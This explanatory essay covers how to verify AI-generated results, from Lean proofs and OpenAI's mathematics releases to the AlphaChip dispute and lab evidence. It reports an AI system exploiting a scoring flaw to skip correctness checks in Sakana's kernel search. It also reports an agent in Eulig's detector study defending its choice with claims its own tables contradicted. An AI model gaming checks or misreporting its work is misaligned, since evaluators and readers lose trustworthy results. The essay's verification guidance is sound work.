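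Most results don't come in this form. OpenAI's large release of October 2026, described below, covered 372 problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count counterexamples for only 78 of them. Some counterexamples also need a proof of their own. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with about n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a positive constant. Because the family is infinite, nobody can check it by counting the pairs in each arrangement.

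### What Lean guarantees

In the programming language Lean, a proof is an expression and the theorem it proves is that expression's type, much as "whole number" is the type of 7. If p is a proof of A, and f is a proof that A implies B, applying f to p gives a proof of B. A program called the *kernel* checks that p has the type f requires, and checks every other step in the same way.

Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The AI system that wrote the proof and the software that helped assemble it can both be unreliable, because the kernel rejects any expression whose type doesn't match the theorem. Proofs can also reuse earlier work from mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

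Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted the proof, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces the failure to a missing check that let a user prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

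A second kernel, nanoda, also accepted Kumar's false proof, because of a different bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) criticises Lean for putting too much into its kernel. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence that a second checker helps, although these bugs were found by a deliberate search and not in a proof that anyone had believed.

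Two kernels with unrelated bugs protect well against accidents, but less well against someone trying to cheat, who can keep searching for a proof that passes both. The Collatz proof combined two separate bugs to do this. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) notes that some people worried AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of writing the proof, but it reports no case of an agent doing so without being asked.

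Lean now comes with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into a second programming language. Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. When the mathematician Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people in the Lean community checked it with con-leche. With several kernels available, false proofs are now less of a concern than valid proofs of a theorem other than the one claimed.

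### What a person still has to check

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalizing mathematics, recommends four checks before relying on AI-written Lean code: that the formal statement matches the theorem, that the code compiles, that the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and that a second kernel also accepts the proof.

For the first question, Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that only requires a, b and c to be natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a statement that is true and too easy to prove is more dangerous.

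Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, and writes this:

```
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (q - p)^2 ≤ 4
```

In ordinary notation, this means that for every N there are two different primes p and q, with p above N, such that (q − p)² is at most 4. With ordinary subtraction, this would be the intended statement, because two large primes can only be that close if they differ by 2. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. For N = 100, one can therefore take p = 101 and q = 2, since Lean evaluates 2 − 101 as 0. A similar choice works for every N because there are infinitely many primes, as Euclid proved. Lean would accept a short proof of the statement, and so would every other kernel. Replacing the last condition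 with q = p + 2 fixes the statement.

An expert would probably spot this in a minute, but some statements are much longer. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond mathlib. The company Axiom has proved a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena reported in November 2026 that no one encountered so far had claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern.

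Xena considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the classification would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that wrongly added a group to the list, because the theorem would then still be true, though weaker than the real one.

Lean makes hidden assumptions easier to find because it can list the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets code compile with part of a proof missing. However, it does not show assumptions in the theorem's statement. A theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" can use only the standard axioms, so a person has to read the conditions as well as the conclusion.

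Software can do some of this work. One tool, described on Reservoir, Lean's package index, takes a reference file that gives the intended statement and leaves the proof blank. It then checks that the finished code proves that statement and uses only the three standard axioms. Rute (2025) praised this approach on the Lean community's forum and warned that AI-written code can change what a familiar notation means. A person still has to get the reference statement right, but that can be far less work than reading the proof. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze points out that a reader had to compare twelve formal statements instead of reading 249 pages.

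Compiling a proof can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone without such a machine would have had to take the result on trust.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website used Xena's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. This is one site's audit of itself, but the errors were in the descriptions of the theorems, not the proofs.

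### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups, each about one problem, and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published work on about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or about 6% of all the problems the model was given.

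Few announcements have included an attempt count this clear, but OpenAI was less open about the individual attempts. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took just as long, the total is about 32 hours for each group published.

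The share of the release with Lean proofs depends on whether one counts groups or manuscripts. Leech and colleagues give 42% with a complete Lean proof, apparently of the 372 groups, which would be about 156. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two counts may well describe the same thing, since 162 would be 44% of the groups, close to Leech and colleagues' 42%. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, marks a group as formalized if OpenAI supplied a formalization for it, so a marked group can still contain manuscripts that Lean has not checked.

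In November, Xena put the figure at around 45% of manuscripts, but this counted any manuscript that came with some Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena expected the remaining formal statements to pass inspection but noted that many had not been inspected.

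One of the best-supported results is a proof by OpenAI's model that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which was proved a month later, is stronger and says that every non-trivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses mathlib's own definition of the function. A mathematician who knows Lean can therefore check in minutes that it is the right theorem, and someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the computer check.

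The number of attempts matters most for the results without Lean proofs. Suppose that, for each problem the model failed to solve, there was a 1% chance that it wrote a wrong proof and OpenAI's own review missed the error. About 3,600 failures would then add about 36 wrong groups to the release. These would all be among the 216 groups whose main theorem had not passed Lean, and would make up about a sixth of them. The real rate is unknown. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to Fortnow's catalogue.

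OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research at this level. OpenAI's revision log listed the three withdrawals on 7 October, and Xena still gave the number as three on 12 November.

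Together, the withdrawals and repairs affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. The rate is low for new research mathematics, but it only includes errors found in the first four days.

### Results that rest on other results

Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of an error in a construction they shared. An error could also invalidate one of the most important results in the release, a 62-page argument by OpenAI's model that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding this for whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do it, but the question for fractions remained open.

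Leech and colleagues point out that this 62-page argument depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. One is about elliptic curves, and the other is about a link between number theory and highly symmetric functions called modular forms. If the argument and the two results each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole proof would have a 73% chance (0.9³). The same model wrote all three and may have made related mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

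A Lean proof of the 62 pages alone would establish only that no algorithm exists if the two supporting results hold, and those results would need proofs of their own. An error in either one would leave Hilbert's question for fractions unresolved, though the answer could still be right. Experts with limited time should therefore probably read the supporting results first, because other work may also come to depend on them.

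### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Expert reading can still be necessary when a computer has checked every step. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote the first Yang-Mills theory in 1954. Physicists use a quantum version to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that it is, and supplied a Lean proof. The proof does not cover the "mass gap", the other half of the Millennium Prize problem on the theory.

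A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the result. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the existence proof as part of a larger AI result about the theory of the strong force and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were concentrating on whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

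In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This kind of gap can matter a great deal, because mathematicians have long known how to construct quantum field theories in which particles never interact, so a theorem showing only that some quantum field theory exists would not be new. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, which provided an independent check, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues considered the hard question to be "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid.

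The committee accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean could not have detected this because its kernel checks only whether each step is valid, so it can't identify who thought of a step first or whether a theorem is new. Novelty was the problem in October 2025, when OpenAI staff announced that Erdős problems had been solved, although solutions had already been published.

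Out of caution, the committee withheld the proof during the review, which prevented other experts from examining it and caused considerable controversy. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but they concluded that the group that applies such a policy should not also set it. They released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

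Matrix multiplication shows what mathematicians gain from proving a result again. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger grids if each grid is split into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on. This reduces the number of steps to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Before October 2026, the best known methods had shown that it was at most about 2.37.

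OpenAI's October release included a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25. Outsiders soon proved the bound again. Three weeks after the release, Shpilka (2026) worked through the method and gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Rafael Pass also published independent work on the bound.

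Re-proving a result can reveal errors that a reader would miss, because the second author has to make each step work instead of accepting it because it sounds plausible. A proof that takes a different route is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the original, so it is a more independent check than an exposition, which follows the original argument and could copy the mistake. An explicit algorithm also helps, because people can run it on small cases.

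On 24 November OpenAI went further and proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. This required a lower bound, a proof that no method can do better. Lower bounds are harder to test than upper bounds because an algorithm can confirm an upper bound, but no number of failed attempts to find a faster one can confirm a lower bound. A formal proof is therefore especially valuable here.

OpenAI released Lean code that proves the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 over every field (any number system with ordinary arithmetic). *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outsiders rebuilt the code from scratch and ran it through two kernels, which accepted all 95,910 declarations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) calls the machine-checked proof partial. One step missing from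 OpenAI's code was the one from its lower bound to ordinary Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that computer scientists use to measure how hard a problem is. Go Check Yourself has since proved that step in Lean.

### Understanding and importance

A correct proof can still be very hard to learn from. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October release a watershed and credits it with some tremendous ideas, but describes the papers as "atrociously written". If other mathematicians cannot follow an argument, they can cite its conclusion but will struggle to use its ideas elsewhere. This is a further reason to value expositions and second proofs of results that Lean has checked.

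Mathematicians also disagree about how much a solved problem is worth. TechSpot reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for the zeta function result. Calegari argues that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics, would not have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. The two views are compatible, because a result can be extremely hard to reach and still leave most of a subject's questions open. A better exponent also doesn't guarantee faster software. The exponent only describes how the work grows for very large grids, and a method with a lower one can be slower at every size that people use.

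The proof of the 9/4 exponent also contained an important result that OpenAI had not announced. To reach the lower bound, the model first proved that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a constant amount of work per item. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), earlier lower bounds for Boolean circuits on problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to the length of the list, and computer scientists had wanted a stronger one since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the result, but two outside mathematicians recognised it when they read the published proof.

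## Checking engineering and computational results

An engineering claim is usually that a new method outperforms existing ones, for example by producing faster code or better chips. Lean can't check this because the comparison depends on which existing methods the developers chose, how well they set those methods up and which program scored the results. Outsiders can check most of such a claim with days or weeks of computing.

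1. Rerun the code on the original data, several times, because many methods use random numbers and give a different result each time.
2. Audit the scoring program. Feed it wrong answers to see whether it rejects them, and measure the results again with separate software.
3. Tune the *baselines*, the existing methods in the comparison, as hard as the new method.
4. Match computing power and training data. A fair comparison shows better results in the same time or equal results in less time, as Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, points out.
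5. Test on cases that someone chose after the developers had stopped changing the method.

A successful rerun is weak evidence by itself. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Auto-Research* that AI-written code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, and a rerun would repeat that mistake.

Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when it isn't. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs. A team tries 20 settings of its own method, which differ only by luck, and reports the best, but runs the old method only once. On average, the best of 20 draws from a bell curve is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method will appear better by about 0.019. Gaps of that size matter in the dispute below.

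### Google's chip-placement claim

A chip's large components, such as memory arrays, are called *macros*. Hundreds of thousands or millions of small logic cells fill the space around them. The macros' positions affect the length of the wires, and therefore the chip's speed and power use.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021) reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could place the macros in under six hours, and that the resulting layouts matched or beat human engineers' layouts on every key measure. They trained the system on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and tested it on five others. Google now calls the system AlphaChip.

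AlphaChip places one macro at a time on a grid. When all of them are down, a program estimates where the small cells would go and calculates a proxy cost. With the weights that outside researchers later used on the advice of Google engineers, this is

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion,

where each term is on a standardized scale and lower is better. The reward is the negative of this cost. Engineers get much better measurements later, after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire. Those measurements include timing, which the proxy leaves out.

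One of the baselines was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. It moves and swaps macros at random and keeps the changes that improve the layout's score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that worsen the score, but fewer as the run goes on.

### The critics' reruns and Google's reply

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published a rerun of AlphaChip, using Google's released code and rebuilding parts that Google had supplied only as compiled programs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool both did better than AlphaChip. Markov combined these results with an unpublished study by a second Google team, which had also found that better-tuned annealing usually beat AlphaChip. He argued that the *Nature* paper had used weak baselines, tested too few blocks and claimed timing gains for a method that did not optimize timing. The paper also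 did not mention a step that used component positions from commercial software. In the 2023 rerun, those positions improved key measures by 7% to 10%.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run their method. They objected mainly to the lack of pre-training, comparing it to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it had seen a game. In their own experiment on a public processor design called Ariane, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. They also objected that the San Diego team had used too little computing power, stopped training early and tested on outdated chip technology. They said an internal committee had found that the second Google team's experiments did not support that team's conclusions.

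These objections were reasonable, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to address them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. A journal accepted their revised study in December 2025.

| | *Nature* paper | First rerun | Updated rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs gathering experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
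| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Under 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The updated rerun still used half as much hardware as the original. Cheng and colleagues defend this by citing follow-up work in which Google recommended using eight graphics processors and found that extra experience-gathering programs speed up training without improving the result. They also doubled the number of training rounds, to 400. The best evidence that they ran the method properly is their result on Google's public version of Ariane. Google had reported a proxy cost of 0.787, and their runs reached 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it.

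The next table shows the results for BlackParrot, a public processor design with 220 macros, in 7 nm technology. The timing column shows the total amount by which signals arrive late, so smaller is better.

| Method | Total wire | Timing shortfall | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 11.4 m | 2,044 ns | 56 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
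| RePlAce (academic software) | 6.7 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human engineer | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. It cut the wire length here by 22%, and on another 7 nm design AlphaChip failed to converge without it. But the pre-trained version still ranked below every alternative in the table, while using eight GPUs and hundreds of CPU threads.

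AlphaChip's result on BlackParrot was one of its worse ones. Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on wire length in seven and on proxy cost in six, but AlphaChip had the better timing total in at least five. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine.

Some of these differences are too small to trust from a single run. On Google's version of Ariane, annealing's cost of 0.750 was only 0.011 lower than the pre-trained AlphaChip's. Cheng and colleagues measured the noise by repeating runs on their own 7 nm version of Ariane. AlphaChip's cost averaged 0.949 over nine runs and annealing's averaged 0.926 over ten, each with a standard deviation of 0.010. That gap is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The timing gap is only about two standard errors. However, all nine AlphaChip runs started without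 pre-training, so they don't measure how much the pre-trained version varies.

The baselines improved too. Cheng and colleagues ran 80 copies of the annealing program and stopped nine times to replace the weaker copies with duplicates of the best eight. This cut the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with their earlier annealing program, using a quarter of the processor threads. When a baseline can improve that much, whoever sets it up can strongly influence which method wins. The critics' comparison could also be biased this way, because they improved annealing over several years and ran AlphaChip mostly on its default settings. Google also recommends a newer option for placing the small cells, but the critics left it out of their main comparison because they were testing the method in the *Nature* paper.

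When the critics reran their experiment, removing the starting positions from commercial software no longer made AlphaChip's layouts worse. Goldie and colleagues had maintained that it didn't. The *Nature* paper should still have mentioned the use of those positions.

### A proxy that leaves out timing

On BlackParrot, the human engineer's layout had a proxy cost of 1.186, far worse than the pre-trained AlphaChip's 0.908. But after routing, the human layout had 27% less wire than AlphaChip's and about a quarter of its timing shortfall. AlphaChip had been trained to lower the proxy cost, which here did not lead to a better layout after routing.

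Cheng and colleagues took 30 good AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by final measurements. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total timing. If there are no ties, two layouts picked at random are in the same order on both measures with probability (1 + τ)/2. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore has less wire about 70% of the time and better timing about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

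Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with a high proxy cost. Leaving those out does tend to lower the correlation. But an optimizer spends the end of its run choosing between good layouts, so the correlation among good layouts is what matters at that stage. They also point out, correctly, that weak proxies are common in machine learning and can still be useful. But when the proxy is weak, a lower proxy cost is little evidence of a better chip, whether AlphaChip or annealing achieves it.

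### Why the dispute stayed open

Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment because Google has not released the TPU blocks. This is understandable, since the blocks are valuable trade secrets, but it leaves everyone arguing about substitutes. The critics have also had trouble sharing their data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the first rerun and never received them. Cheng and colleagues have since published their data and scripts, but had to disguise the 12 nm results to protect the manufacturer's secrets. Commercial software licences also often prohibit publishing comparisons.

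The most direct test would be to manufacture the same chip twice, once with AlphaChip's layout and once with the best alternative. Nobody is likely to pay for that. Simulation after routing is much cheaper and nearly as informative, but only someone with access to the TPU blocks could do it.

Google ran a similar test in May 2020. According to Goldie and colleagues, engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. If the tools were equal and the blocks independent, a result at least as lopsided as the first would happen about 5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as the second about once in 2,000 times. Google has not published the layouts, so outsiders can't check how well the commercial tools were set up.

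AlphaChip's supporters also point to shipped products. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. The layouts were therefore good enough to manufacture, and engineers with a lot to lose kept choosing them, but annealing or a current commercial tool might have done as well or better on those blocks. Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call it absurd to think Google would compromise a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. They are probably right about the incentives, but a company can sincerely prefer a method that isn't the best available.

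Both sides' results could be correct. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPU generations before it places the current ones. A system trained this way could do very well on Google's next chip and badly on an unfamiliar processor. Markov accepts that it might help with successive revisions of one design. That would make it useful, but much narrower than the tool the *Nature* paper described.

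*Nature* did not settle the technical question either, and it published no rerun of its own. In September 2023 it warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in doubt, and a day later it withdrew an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego researchers (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as concluding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum left the major concerns unanswered.

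Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip, and Kahng helped create RePlAce. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose in his article that he had co-written the unpublished Google study. The journal has attached an expression of concern to the article while it investigates the disclosures. Markov also alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. Rerunning the experiments cannot settle whether misconduct occurred.

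Public files matter more than anyone's neutrality here because anyone can now rerun the annealing results, and several outsiders have done so successfully. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims as of November 2025. The public evidence in 2026 strongly favours the critics on public designs but is much less informative about the TPU. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself, which still looks like the quickest way to change this assessment.

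Reinforcement learning may yet work for chip placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that it is better to learn the reward from expert layouts because placement quality depends on many things besides wire length.

### Sakana's scoring program

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer. The system rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic inside AI models. It generated many versions of each kernel, and a scoring program kept the fast ones that gave correct answers. Sakana reported that the rewritten kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code.

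Sakana had published the kernels, so people could run them. Within about a day, a user on X retested one with a reported speedup of roughly 150 times and found that it was about three times slower than the standard version. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a bug in the code and pointed out that Sakana's two timing runs had given very different results. Sakana then confirmed that its system had found a flaw in how the scoring program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark tasks. Sakana strengthened the tests for correctness and speed and said it would revise the paper. Its researchers later released a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

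A search for the fastest program is very good at finding flaws in the correctness check. If one candidate in 1,000 wrongly passes the check and appears 100 times faster because it skips the work, a long search will probably produce one, and sorting by speed will put it at the top of the list. Even though the overall false-positive rate is low, the results people look at first are the most likely to be wrong.

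Simple arithmetic can catch the worst cases without anyone reading the code. If a task has to move 4 gigabytes through memory that carries 2 terabytes a second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds means that the program skipped some of the work or that the timer is wrong.

### AI research done by AI

An AI system that does AI research often both runs the experiments and writes them up, so a reader needs to check the write-up against the numbers. Kong and colleagues describe one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They warn that a fluent manuscript can hide unsupported claims, and that AI-generated ideas often turn out weaker once someone implements them.

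Comparing an agent's score with human results makes overstatement easier to spot. Suppose an agent has to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has not seen. If the starting method scores 50 and the human one scores 60, an agent that reaches 52 has achieved 20% of the human gain. A write-up that reported only the improvement over the starting method would be true, but readers would not know how much better people had done.

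Research without a single target number needs human judges. One option is to give an agent a question from unpublished work and ask the original researchers to assess the result. They know the problem well, and the agent can't copy a published answer. However, they may judge an approach more harshly if it differs from their own.

### Testing the explanation as well as the answer

A method can pass all five checks on its results and still come with a false explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in a simulated particle detector buried in ice. AI agents had to distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of the particles' light. Light from a muon arrives in a sharp early burst followed by a thin tail, while light from an electron is more spread out in time. One good measure is therefore the share of an event's photons that arrive within about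 a nanosecond of the first.

Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, five under each of four sets of instructions, and eight more with two Gemini 2.5 models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Instructions | Wrong-mechanism cases, Claude | Wrong-mechanism cases, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
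| Partly false background information | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

A trial counted as a wrong-mechanism case if the result held up on the agent's own data but the explanation either contradicted that data or was more general than the data supported.

In all three open-question cases, the agent mistook what was mostly an effect of photon count for a sharper early burst of light from electrons than from muons. Each agent measured the share of photons arriving in roughly the first quarter of an event's total duration. With the detector 10 metres away, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But at that distance an electron event had a median of 114 photons and a muon event 14, and an event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one, which lengthens the first quarter. If most of the light arrives within 15 nanoseconds and one photon arrives at 80, the first quarter lasts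 20 nanoseconds and includes almost all the light.

At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had about four photons, the shares were equal at 51%. A fixed one-nanosecond window at 10 metres reversed the order, with 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. The three agents could have found this in their own data, but none made the calculation.

Eulig proposes a check that needs only the agent's claim. The checker uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent didn't use as support, then runs the simulation to test the prediction. This exposed four of the seven wrong-mechanism cases. The other three, the open-question cases, needed the fixed-window calculation, which requires already knowing a good measure and so won't help much with a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the trials, so catching all seven doesn't show how well they would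 work on new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass the prediction check by chance.

The sample is small and comes from one simulated detector, and only one person classified the trials. Eulig therefore claims only that the failure exists and makes no claim about how common it is. An agent that was honest in one part of a trial was not always honest in another. All five Claude agents given the partly false background information rejected the false part after checking the data, but one of them then defended its own choice with claims that its own tables contradicted.

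Eulig accepts that checking answers on *held-out data*, data kept back from the developers or the agent, is enough when the method will be used under the same conditions as the test. A classifier for one detector at a fixed distance can be useful even if nobody understands why it works. The open-question agents' measure would have passed such a test at 10 metres. But a scientific explanation normally claims to apply beyond the conditions that produced it, so it needs a test under different ones. Similarly, good results on unseen TPU blocks would be enough for Google to use AlphaChip on the next TPU, but the claim that it places macros better in general needs tests on other companies' chips.

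## Checking laboratory results in materials and biology

A laboratory test answers one narrow question about one sample. An X-ray pattern can help identify a powder, but it can't show whether the powder would work in a battery. Claims about new materials and proteins therefore need several kinds of evidence with different sources of error.

| Evidence | What it shows | Useful control | Typical error |
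|---|---|---|---|
| A predicted property | A calculation favours the substance | The same calculation on substances with known results | The calculation leaves out something important, such as disorder |
| A substance made | The recipe yields a product | The same procedure with one ingredient missing | Leftover ingredients or impurities pass for the product |
| Its identity confirmed | The product has the claimed composition and structure | A comparison with known alternatives | A wrong structure fits the data well |
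| Its function shown | The substance does its job under the test conditions | One substance that should work and one that shouldn't | The signal comes from the instrument, or the substance sticks to everything |
| The result repeated elsewhere | The result doesn't depend on one laboratory | A fresh sample made from the written recipe | The second laboratory reuses the first one's sample or analysis |

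Many announcements, including the one about Claude's enzyme system, stop partway down this table.

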